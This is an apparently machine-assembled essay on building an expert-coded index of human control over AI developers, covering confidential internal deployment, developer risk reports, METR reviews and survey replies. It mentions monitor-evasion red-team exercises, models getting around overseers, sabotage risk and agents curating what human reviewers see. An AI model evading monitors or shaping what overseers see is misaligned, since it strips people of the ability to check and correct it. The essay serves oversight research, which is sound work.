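# Scoring human control over AI when much of the evidence is confidential

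## What expert coders would score and what they cannot see

An expert-coded index is a set of scores that specialists assign by judgement to things that nobody can count directly. The best-known examples rate countries. To score how free elections were, for example, the organisers of a democracy index write a question with fixed answers and ask people who know the country to pick one for each year. A human control index would apply the same method to the companies that build advanced AI. Its experts, usually called coders, would rate each developer every year on how far people still direct its AI systems, check what the systems do, and remain able to stop them.

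The method assumes that coders can find out what happened. They usually can for elections, but much of the record of how AI developers use AI internally is confidential, so a coder may have to score a practice that no outsider has observed.

### How V-Dem turns judgement into scores

The natural model is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset with 531 indicators, each a single question. The latest update covers 182 countries, and more than 5,000 experts have contributed ratings. The project's staff fill in matters of record, while the experts answer questions that need judgement about how things work in practice.

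Most of those questions have ordered answers. One is whether an election was free of violence by people other than the government and its agents. A coder answers 0 for widespread violence with many deaths or displaced people, 1 for significant violence confined to limited parts of the country, 2 for outbursts of a day or two in a small area, 3 for a few isolated acts in which nobody died, and 4 for no such violence. The descriptions give coders in different countries a common reference for their judgments. But the step from 1 to 2 may be larger or smaller than the step from 3 to 4, and one coder's 2 may be another's 1. V-Dem tries to correct for these differences between coders with a statistical measurement model and with invented test cases that many coders rate.

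V-Dem aims for five experts for each question, country and year, and for version 16 it recruited an average of 5.1 for each combination of country and survey. At least three of the five should be nationals or permanent residents of the country. With each rating, coders also enter a number from 1 to 100 for how confident they are that the rating is correct. V-Dem weights the raw scores by this confidence when it averages them into a starting estimate for its model.

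Where V-Dem measures both the law and the practice, it builds its indices mainly on the practice. That choice also suits AI. A company policy requiring engineers to review what AI systems write is good to have, but like a constitutional clause on free elections, it is weak evidence of what people actually did.

V-Dem's rules for recruiting experts would work poorly for AI. V-Dem avoids experts who are beholden to powerful actors and disqualifies people with close ties to parties or senior officials. Applied to AI, these rules would exclude the developer's employees, and probably its contractors and grant recipients, who together are most of the people with first-hand knowledge. A political scientist can live in a country and see much of how it is run while staying independent of its government, but very few people can see that much of an AI company and still be independent of it.

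Coppedge and colleagues are not very worried about secrecy because, they say, a secretive regime may hide the true value of the goods its economy produces but cannot hide the existence of an election. Almost everyone who lives in the country, studies it or reports on it has an interest in following the result. A deeper difference, then, is that an AI system a company uses only on its own premises has no such audience.

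### Human control in parts that a coder can rate

"Control" means different things to different writers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the discussion as diverse and divided, and offers a framework in which people need not control AI systems as long as humanity keeps control of the things it cares about. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is about whole societies. One of its examples is a state that is funded by taxes on AI profits instead of on its citizens' labour, and so has little incentive to represent them. These may turn out to be the more important questions, but no coder could answer them for each company in each year.

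Coders need a narrower definition. Here, human control means the degree to which people direct, check and can stop a developer's AI systems. It has four parts, and a coder with the right records could rate each one separately.

| Part | What the coder has to judge | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Do people choose what the AI systems work on? | Research plans; logs of who started which task; lists of decisions handed to AI |
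| Reviewing actions | Do people examine what the systems do, and understand it well enough to reject it? | Review logs; reviewers' working time; samples of approved work |
| Stopping | Can a person halt a system, and does it then stop? | Lists of what the systems may do without permission; results of shutdown tests |
| Learning of failures | When a system does something it should not, who finds out, and how soon? | Incident records; internal alerts; notices to boards and authorities |

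The clause about understanding comes from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which holds that a person has oversight of AI research and development to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it. Someone who approves work they cannot follow meets only half of this definition. The paper also separates oversight capacity, meaning the available expertise, staff time and tools, from the oversight people achieve, since a company may have the capacity but not use it because of cost or negligence. A coder should therefore rate what people did to set goals, review work and discover failures. Stopping is an exception, because a shutdown procedure that nobody has needed still counts as control if somebody has tested it.

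Chan and colleagues also define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Suppose a company's AI systems produce ten times as much code as last year, while its engineers spend the same amount of time reading the same number of lines. The share of code they read has fallen to a tenth of what it was, but an index that counted hours of review would show no change. This is a reason to ask expert coders what share of the work is reviewed.

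Whether strength in one part can make up for weakness in another is a matter of theory, and V-Dem compromises. Its electoral democracy index is the midpoint between a weighted average of five components, which lets high scores offset a low one, and the product of the same five, which a single low score pulls down sharply. A developer that scores 0.9 out of 1 on three parts of control and 0.1 on stopping would have an equally weighted average of 0.70 and a product of about 0.07, giving a midpoint of about 0.39. That seems about right for a company whose staff read everything and can halt almost nothing, though someone who thinks the ability to stop is indispensable would want it lower.

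Coders would score each developer for each year, as V-Dem's coders score each country. Scoring the developer as a whole makes sense because the same management decides on staffing, permissions and review rules. A year is long in this field, though, and a company could drop human code review in July. V-Dem lets its coders date a change to the exact day and weights the yearly value by days, and a human control index could do the same. The yearly score would still average over teams that work in quite different ways.

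### An example indicator

One indicator shows the difficulty. Expert coders would score how much of the work that AI agents did inside the company this year was reviewed by people. AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing a program, without instructions at each step. The answers could be as follows.

0. Almost none. People looked at agents' work only after something had gone wrong.
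1. A little. People made spot checks or responded to automatic alerts, and most consequential actions took effect unseen.
2. Some. People reviewed consequential actions in certain teams or for certain kinds of work, and seldom elsewhere.
3. Most. People reviewed the large majority of consequential actions before these took effect, with known exceptions.
4. All consequential actions. A person reviewed every one before it took effect.

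An action is consequential if it changes a model in training, a security setting, or software that others depend on, or if it reaches systems outside the company. Fixing the spacing in a private script is not consequential.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. That share measures how much code there is to review, so a high figure does not by itself mean a low score for human control. A company where AI writes 95% of the code earns a 4 if engineers check every consequential change, while one where AI writes 30% earns a 0 if nobody reviews it.

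To choose between the five answers, a coder would need to know how many consequential actions agents took, what they were permitted to do without asking, and what fraction of the actions a person examined beforehand. The coder would also need to know whether practice differed between teams or slipped before a product launch, and whether the reviewers understood what they approved. Published figures don't include any of these facts. Chan and colleagues propose metrics that would help with most of them, including lists of the permissions that AI systems hold, records of how researchers spend their time, and retrospectives that trace known defects back to what review missed. The company would have to supply nearly all of this information.

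Whether reviewers understood the code is the hardest of these facts to establish. Bodkin and colleagues call approval of AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless". They know of no published scheme for frontier AI developers that makes continued work conditional on evidence that the responsible people understand what they are building. They propose one in which independent auditors would pick a piece of work and question its human contributors, who would have to answer without AI help. Until somebody does this, coders will often find that no information on reviewers' understanding exists. Coders should record information that nobody seems to have collected as "unknown", and information that the developer has but will not release, such as a log, as "withheld".

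Two careful coders could give Anthropic very different scores. The company reported that as of August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. Bodkin and colleagues relate that, under the company's definition, this means the AI completes most of a task from a general request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. A coder who saw only this might well give a 3. But Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding tool Claude Code, has published a list of steps of AI adoption and placed Anthropic on the third, pushing toward the fourth. On the third step, reviews are automatic and people manage by exception. A coder who started from Cherny's account would give a 1. The two accounts may be compatible, since a person can approve a finished result without looking at any of the actions that produced it. Only internal records could establish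 which score is more accurate.

Open-source projects are easier to assess because their code and the discussion around it are public. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects and found that output had grown while human review comments per line of code had fallen, with far lower rates still for accounts that run automated fleets of agents. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since a reviewer can read closely and write nothing, but any outsider can repeat the measurement. Outsiders have no comparable measure for the developers' own closed projects.

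### Three bodies of evidence that stay inside

Most of what a coder lacks falls under internal deployments, safety procedures or incident records.

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, whether or not the company also releases it. The example indicator covers only such use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, describes internally deployed systems as the least transparent to the AI research community and the least understood by it, and acknowledges a significant information gap about how companies arrange these deployments. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that users of a released product run into its faults and complain, and the company often responds, while internal use produces no such signals. According to the same paper, as of January 2026 regulation required minimal disclosure about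 internal development and use, and most duties began only with external release.

Safety procedures are the rules and routines by which staff test, monitor and restrain AI systems. Many companies publish the rules, but the coder needs to know whether staff followed them, on which systems, and what they did when the rules conflicted with a deadline. That evidence is in review logs, meeting notes and employees' memories.

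Incident records cover cases where a system did something it should not have done, or nearly did. They are direct evidence on the fourth part of control. They also provide evidence on the other three, because an account of a failure usually shows who was watching and who could intervene. If a coder sees no incidents for a developer in a given year, the coder cannot tell whether the year was safe or incidents were poorly recorded.

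The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these gaps as "information asymmetries", one of four broad obstacles to managing AI risk. More than 100 experts helped to prepare the report, and its advisory panel included nominees from over 30 countries. Developers know which safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, and outsiders mostly do not. Leading companies also have in-house systems that are more capable than anything available to the public, so a researcher who tests every released model still misses the most capable ones. The report also finds too little incident reporting and monitoring for anyone to assess how well current practices reduce risk or how consistently companies carry them out. Coders would need to know how consistent a company is to choose between a 2 and a 3 on the example indicator.

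Bengio and colleagues note that several jurisdictions have set up transparency and incident-reporting rules, though in February 2026 these were too new for anyone to judge their usefulness. In the meantime, policymakers face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks ineffective or harmful measures and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Coders face a smaller version of this dilemma because they must submit scores every year, before the evidence is in.

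Companies have respectable reasons for keeping much of this confidential. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies may legitimately withhold information about training data to protect intellectual property, keep a competitive advantage and secure their models, but add that non-disclosure can also conceal problematic practices. The same reasons apply to the three bodies of evidence to different degrees. A description of what an unreleased system does for its developer is a trade secret. An attacker could use a full account of how a company monitors its agents to find gaps in the monitoring. Incident files name employees, and records of researchers' working time are personal data. Chan and colleagues accept that commercial sensitivity or individual privacy may justify showing some metrics only to a select group, such as outside auditors or key government officials.

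These reasons do not obviously cover the answer that a coder needs. A company could state that people reviewed most of its agents' consequential actions without revealing any code or engineers' names, because an answer on a five-step scale discloses very little. But a coder has no reason to believe that answer without supporting evidence, and this evidence has the strongest claim to secrecy. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially, possibly as industry-wide aggregates, including figures on the use of AI for high-stakes decisions and on cases of AI systems subverting the research process. This would not make it easier to score individual developers, because an aggregate hides each company's share of the total, and a developer's score would have to rest on that share. For outsiders working from public sources, they suggest starting with the number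 of researchers a company employs and how it divides its computing power, but a coder cannot learn from either figure who reviewed the agents' actions.

### What already exists

No expert-coded index of human control over AI appears to be running as of October 2026. A brief search of the web and research preprints found none, though it could have missed a small or unpublished effort. Several related projects do exist.

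The most formal proposal is from Moon and Boudreaux (2026) at the research organisation RAND. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, they write that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the loss of human decision-making, and they derive some from social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions. Their metrics are based on decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle an outcome if they agree. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members are decisive and no smaller group is. If two of the five seats go to AI systems, the smallest decisive group still has three members, but it needs only one human instead of three. At the extreme of the process they model, a single minimal coalition decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the smallest ones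 are, and who belongs to them.

They name three ways this can happen: humans lose their places in decisions, AI systems gain places, or AI systems come to shape which options reach the human decision-makers. The third should worry anyone who designs a review indicator. If agents select which changes go to a person and write the summaries of those changes, the company can report a high rate of human review even though the reviewers see only what the agents chose to show them. A coder would have to look at who fills the review queue as well as how much of it people review. Applying the RAND metrics to a developer would also require knowing who takes part in its decisions, which again raises the problem of access.

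Other projects measure related things. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) rates conversations on Claude.ai by their potential to disempower the user, using ordered levels with written descriptions much like V-Dem's. For reliance, for example, "none" means that AI is one tool among many, and "moderate" means that the user has difficulty functioning without it. The levels show that judgements of this sort can be put on a scale, but they cover a product's users, not the company's control over its own systems. *Tracking AI Influence* is a website that gathers existing metrics of AI's influence on the economy, culture and other parts of society. It has no panel of coders.

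*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) is the proposal closest in method. It cites V-Dem as a precedent and proposes that a panel of experts from industry, academia, government and civil society settle the design through the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. The index would measure power between groups of people, such as technology companies' power over universities, so a developer whose staff had lost all control of its systems might still rank as very powerful. The index is also still a concept. The paper concentrates on the theoretical framework, which is the first of ten steps that a standard handbook lists for building a composite index, and leaves the future panel to find data sources and decide how to handle missing data.

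## What developers publish about themselves

A panel scoring human control would probably start with self-disclosure, meaning the documents a developer publishes about itself. All coders can read the same text, and the larger companies publish enough each year for coders to work from. But the developer chooses what to include, and outsiders can rarely check its claims about its internal work.

Developers publish three kinds of document that are relevant to scoring. A safety framework sets out how a company will assess and limit the dangers of its models. A system card comes with a new model and describes how the company tested it and which safeguards it has. A risk report appears at intervals and gives the company's case for how dangerous its models are, including unreleased models it uses internally.

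### Policy, claim and evidence

Suppose a company's stated policy is that an engineer must approve every change an AI agent makes to its training code. If the company writes a year later that engineers approved all such changes, it is claiming that staff followed the policy. Evidence for that claim would come from a check that could have contradicted it, such as a count from the review logs or an auditor's attempt to get an unapproved change through.

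The policy alone cannot justify a 4 on the example indicator. The coder can still treat it as some evidence, because a company with no rule on review is unlikely to review everything.

The weight the claim deserves depends partly on what the company risks by making a false one. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risks from internal use. Such documents give regulators a written record to consult if a safety claim later proves inaccurate. This argument holds for plain falsehoods but is weaker for vague statements, which nobody can later show to be false. Charnock and colleagues also concede that an outsider without access to the models and the systems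 around them can hardly confirm a report, so a developer could understate its risks unnoticed.

Anthropic has pointed out that a claim based on a test is only as good as the test. According to a company post that Ryan describes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on a set of tests somebody built.

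### Which parts of control the documents cover

Safety frameworks are mostly policy. The clauses of SB 53 that Charnock and colleagues quote require a developer to describe how it handles catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people or tools overseeing it. New York's RAISE Act has a similar clause. A framework written to satisfy these laws should therefore help with the stopping and reviewing parts of human control. These clauses do not require the developer to say who decides what its AI systems work on.

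System cards contain more evidence, but most of it is about the model. Test results on how well a model writes code, or how often it deceives its users, help a coder judge how much control the model needs, but not how much control people exercise. Developers also time system cards to model releases, so Charnock and colleagues point out that work unconnected to any release, such as ongoing research with internal models, may go unreported. They prefer a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly.

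Risk reports come closest to what a coder needs. An appendix to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors internal use, including automated monitoring after the fact, review of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), sandboxing (running agents in a closed environment), and classifiers that block certain actions. The appendix also discusses the limitations of these measures, and elsewhere the report describes a review before internal deployment. All this bears on reviewing, stopping and learning of failures. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report is 186 pages long and covers February to July. Having fixed dates is useful for an index that scores by year.

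### A checklist for internal use

Charnock and colleagues listed what developers should disclose about internally deployed models. They count a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. The human control index likewise counts the in-house use of released models.

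The list has four categories. Under capabilities, a developer would say how its internal models compare with its public ones and how much computing power it gives them. Under usage, it would say what tasks the models do, whether they usually run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering, and what share of changes to its training pipelines a human expert reviews. Safety mitigations cover monitoring and other safeguards, along with the developer's attempts to defeat them. Governance covers prohibited uses, who has access, which worrying behaviours the developer watches for and what it plans to do about them.

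These items give a coder different kinds of information. A list of prohibited uses is a policy. The proportion of changes reviewed is a claim until somebody checks it against the logs, while the result of a serious attempt to fool a monitor is evidence of how well that monitor works.

Charnock and colleagues expect companies to object to the full list, so they pick four items that they think have large benefits and only minor drawbacks. These are the behaviours monitored and the planned responses, the broad difference in capabilities between internal and public models, the safeguards in place, and the proportion of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews. The last item nearly matches the example indicator, but it covers only one class of actions. A company that published this proportion every quarter would give coders a basis for choosing between a 2 and a 4 for that class.

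The table below applies the four categories to Anthropic and OpenAI. It draws mainly on Anthropic's August risk report and OpenAI's 2026 description of how it monitors its internal coding agents, and also uses a few of the companies' other statements. Charnock and colleagues are the source for the OpenAI statements and those about Anthropic's Mythos model. The phrase about merged code comes from the August report, as quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

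| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | What these statements leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test results for Mythos, published before its release | The "mini" and "nano" models are smaller, faster variants of the flagship | How far the internal models of a later date are ahead of public ones |
| Usage | Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into production | Researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug a training run | What share of the work a person reviewed |
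| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, pull request reviews, sandboxing and blocking classifiers | Monitoring of internal coding agents for signs of misalignment | How often something gets past these measures |
| Governance | A 24-hour window for alignment stress tests before wide internal use of Mythos Preview | The roles of its safety oversight and security incident teams; a policy on how staff can raise concerns | Whether anyone delayed or stopped a deployment as a result |

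The entries on safeguards and governance are the most definite. A coder can record that both companies monitor internal agents and that OpenAI has named teams to respond to what the monitoring finds. The 24-hour window is unusually precise, and an auditor with access could check whether Anthropic kept to it.

The usage entries are vague on the details the example indicator requires. A "large majority" of merged code could be 60% or 95%. Anthropic wrote that Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", but didn't give the number of staff or list the tasks. OpenAI's sentence about Codex leaves it unclear whether the agent only reported problems in the training run or also fixed them without asking. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company might prefer to leave this out because admitting that models work with little human oversight could attract regulators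 and bad press. They suggest letting companies publish a summary and give the sensitive details to trusted outsiders. None of the usage statements in the table includes the share of work a person reviewed, so a coder would have to record it as missing.

Outsiders have begun to supply evidence about safeguards. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced AI models and assesses the risks they pose. Its *Updates* page lists two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks trying to defeat a company's monitoring of its own agents. METR reported in March 2026 on an exercise that one of its employees carried out at Anthropic, and in October on a similar one at OpenAI, with a second tester from Redwood Research. Both exercises found previously unknown vulnerabilities. A coder could reasonably mark both companies down for these, but it would be perverse to give a company a higher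 score because it never invited such a test and so has no reported vulnerabilities.

Admitted lapses raise the same difficulty. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that it had failed to notice earlier. Such a long gap counts as evidence on the fourth part of control, learning of failures, even though it concerned chemical and biological misuse and not the company's own agents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the company revealed much that it did not have to, some of it alarming. He was slightly reassured, assuming that Anthropic was not leaving out the worst. A coder also has to make an assumption of this kind and should record it next to the score.

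### How much is missing across the industry

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more than most developers. The AI Agent Index, a yearly survey, covers a wider sample. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a summary from February 2026, says that the latest edition, led by Leon Staufer at Cambridge, examined thirty chat, browser and workflow agents. Each agent had to be publicly available and easy to use, and its developer had to have a market value of more than $1 billion. The researchers used public information and correspondence with developers to cover 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all, as of 31 December 2025.

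The researchers found no public information for 198 of the fields, or about 15%, and safety was one of the two categories where the gaps were concentrated. The safety-related fields include guardrails, sandboxing, third-party tests and known incidents. For browser agents, which operate with the least human involvement, 64% of these fields had no information, compared with 63% for business agents and 43% for chat agents. Twenty-five of the thirty agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had none from outside testers. Of the 13 agents that the researchers considered highly autonomous, only four came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

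Staufer says that developers disclose much more about what their agents can do than about the agents' safety, and he calls this imbalance a weaker form of "safety washing". He adds that many developers publish safety documents about the underlying language model but little about the agent built on it. An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, so documents about the model alone don't fully cover the agent's safety.

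The 15% figure shows why a human control index should publish evidence coverage separately for setting goals, reviewing actions, stopping and learning of failures. Evidence coverage is the share of indicators for a developer and year that rest on actual evidence, and an overall figure of 85% could hide a near-total lack of evidence on one part of control. Coverage would probably also be lower than in Staufer's survey. His team studied products that anyone can try, and it could fill a field with a company's general policy. Internal deployment offers no product to try, and the index would not count a policy as evidence of practice.

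### Figures that companies measure themselves

Coders who are short of evidence will be tempted to use the figures that companies publish about their own reliance on AI. The best known comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development. Outsiders already use this figure as evidence. Nathan Calvin, for example, counts it against the company in a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

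The figure is reasonable evidence that people have handed over the intermediate steps in about a quarter of the work, but poor evidence that they supervise or approve that work, because the company's description of the category already includes supervision. Unless the raters checked separately whether somebody had read and approved the result, the category could include tasks that Claude finished with no one looking.

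Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the 26% figure. This may be the only practical way to classify so many tasks, and it does not make the figure wrong. But an index of human control exists partly because people are unsure how far to trust these systems, so it should not rely on their ratings of how closely people watch them. Anthropic could reduce this concern by having people re-rate a random sample of tasks and publishing how often they agreed with the models. Until then, a coder can use the 26% as a claim about who does the work but should leave it out of any score for human review.

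OpenAI has published a figure that seems to relate more directly to control. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that over half of the company's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. A coder may infer that someone was following those tasks closely enough to step in. The figure leaves out failed tasks, where intervention may have mattered most. It also does not show whether anyone checked the tasks that finished without help.

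A change in this number would also be hard to interpret. If staff intervene in only a fifth of the tasks next year, the agents may have become more competent, or the staff may have stopped watching. Human control would have fallen only in the second case. To tell which had happened, a coder would need to know how many finished tasks a person reviewed, and how often those reviews found something that should have prompted an intervention.

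Staff estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence still. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic reported an average fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. More recently, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That estimate came from interviews and informal polls on Slack. Even if it is roughly right, it does not show how much of the extra output anyone reviews.

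### What METR found when it checked

Outsiders have examined Anthropic's risk reports more closely than any other developer self-disclosures. METR's reviews of these reports mainly cover whether AI might cause a catastrophe or speed up research, so they don't provide a score for human control, but they show how far a careful coder can rely on such a document.

Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, argued that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* rejects this argument. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and badly framed questions, and that earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers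 to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report. It had run its own later tests of the model, and there was no public sign that the model had automated a key field. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A coder who simply trusted Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion on much weaker grounds, and should have given it a low confidence rating.

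Developers can also change a report after it has been reviewed. METR reviewed two versions, dated February 11 and March 3, of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the later one (METR, 2026). Coders should therefore save a copy of each document they use and note its date, or they may disagree only because they read different versions.

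METR published two reviews of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz summarises the outcome as doubts about the method and agreement that the risk is low.

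The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on November 5 and drew on much more data. It centered on a threshold Anthropic had set for itself, the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that its research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also seen the private version. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the central estimate there was just below 2 and that Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private text.

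So the public sentence was arguably true but still gave readers the wrong impression. METR concluded that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Public statements about human control could easily mislead in a similar way. A company whose engineers reviewed 51% of consequential actions could truthfully write that they reviewed most of them, and a coder might score that as a 3, although a 3 requires a large majority.

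### When the reviewer's evidence is also secret

Alongside that review, METR released a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent about 11 weeks on internal data and conducted around 15 interviews with key staff, though Anthropic refused a small number of its requests. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. It sent Anthropic a report of roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

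Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is serious if the worry is that AI is advancing too quickly. The coder still gets METR's conclusion without most of the evidence for it.

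METR's conclusion still deserves more weight than Anthropic's own. METR takes no payment for this work, though KSL notes that the companies give it access and free use of their models. Its agreement with Anthropic also allowed it to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. That helps coders a good deal, because they can score a marked redaction as "withheld" but can't detect a passage that a company never wrote.

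News reports can make a claim look firmer than it was. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR as writing that it was told AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. The Indian Express turned this into the flat statement that human researchers "remain in control of the process". A coder working from the newspaper might record that as an independent finding about human control, although METR was only relaying what it heard at Anthropic.

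The dispute continued when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 a few days later. In the system card, the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thinks METR's findings make that judgement untenable. He acknowledges that METR's estimate was for a different internal model, but thinks the two are close in capability. Coders scoring 2026 could disagree about the system card and METR's conclusion without any of them having seen the redacted evidence.

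## Questionnaires answered by developers

With a questionnaire, an outsider asks every company the same questions, so a coder can compare the answers and see which companies gave none. The outsider also chooses the topics, whereas developers choose which topics their own publications cover.

Two exercises in 2026 put questions to AI developers but treated confidential information in opposite ways. The survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asks companies to leave out anything confidential, because the Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the replies in full. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR confidential answers and access to their internal models, and each decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish.

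### The survey behind the AI Safety Index

The Summer 2026 edition of the index, the fourth so far, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The Institute's staff gathered public material up to 3 June 2026. On 20 April they also emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions: 16 on whistleblowing policies, seven on safety tests by outsiders before a release, three on internal deployment, and nine on safety practices and teams. (The survey's own introduction says 34, apparently because a heading counts six questions on outside tests instead of seven.)

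Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. This was the first time since the first edition that xAI did not reply.

Seven outside experts, whom the Institute picked for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, then graded the companies. They received the survey replies and a sheet of evidence for each domain, and gave each company one letter grade per domain, from A to F. Not every expert graded every domain, and each could decide how much weight to give an indicator. The Institute converted the letters to numbers and averaged them. Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F.

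A human control index could not reuse these grades. The indicator closest to its subject, on internal monitoring and control, shares a single letter grade with the three others in its domain, on safety strategy, safety research and support for outside researchers. The Institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether the panel agreed. The questionnaire replies are more useful to a coder, since the Institute prints them company by company.

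### Three questions on internal deployment

The Institute calls an internal deployment "broad" if many teams in the company have access to the model for normal use. It asked whether outsiders had completed their safety tests before or after broad internal deployment. It also asked what level of safety testing the company requires for such a deployment, with answers ranging from no formal requirements to the same effort as for a public release. Finally, it listed safeguards, such as logging all internal use for at least 30 days, and asked companies to tick the ones they require.

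| Company | Outside tests before or after broad internal use | Testing required | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After | "Other", with a description of its plans and its monitoring | Refers to the previous answer |
| Z.ai | Blank | Formal requirements, less strict than for a release | Four ticked |
| Meta | Before | Blank | Blank |
| Anthropic | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Google DeepMind | Blank | Blank | Blank |

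All five companies returned the form, but nine of the 15 cells are blank. One blank is legitimate, because the question on the timing of outside tests did not apply to Z.ai, which had already said that it commissioned none. That leaves eight blanks out of 14 applicable cells.

Survey fatigue probably doesn't explain the blank answers on internal deployment, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all answered questions in the next part of the survey, about their safety teams and frameworks. But the blanks don't necessarily mean that a company was especially reluctant to discuss internal deployment. The Institute's instructions allow companies to skip any question that is difficult or inconvenient, and companies skipped questions in other parts of the survey too. Anthropic, for instance, left five of the seven questions on outside tests blank.

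Only four of the 15 cells contain a definite answer to the question: OpenAI's "after", Meta's "before" and the two from Z.ai. Some cells are filled in without answering it. OpenAI, for example, did not choose any of the listed levels of testing. It wrote that internal deployment becomes a risk worth considering once models are very capable at hacking, that it is speeding up its work on safeguards, and that an AI system monitors its internal coding agents. This is relevant, but it does not show what testing OpenAI requires before its staff can use a model.

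Even complete answers would not have settled the example indicator, how much of the agents' work people reviewed, because the Institute did not ask how often a person looks at what the agents did. The safeguards on the list are mostly automatic or concern access. Z.ai ticked the analysis of all internal interactions for abnormal activity. That would help a coder with the fourth part of control, learning of failures, but a machine may do the analysis and nobody may read the results. OpenAI's monitor is a model.

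### What a reply is worth

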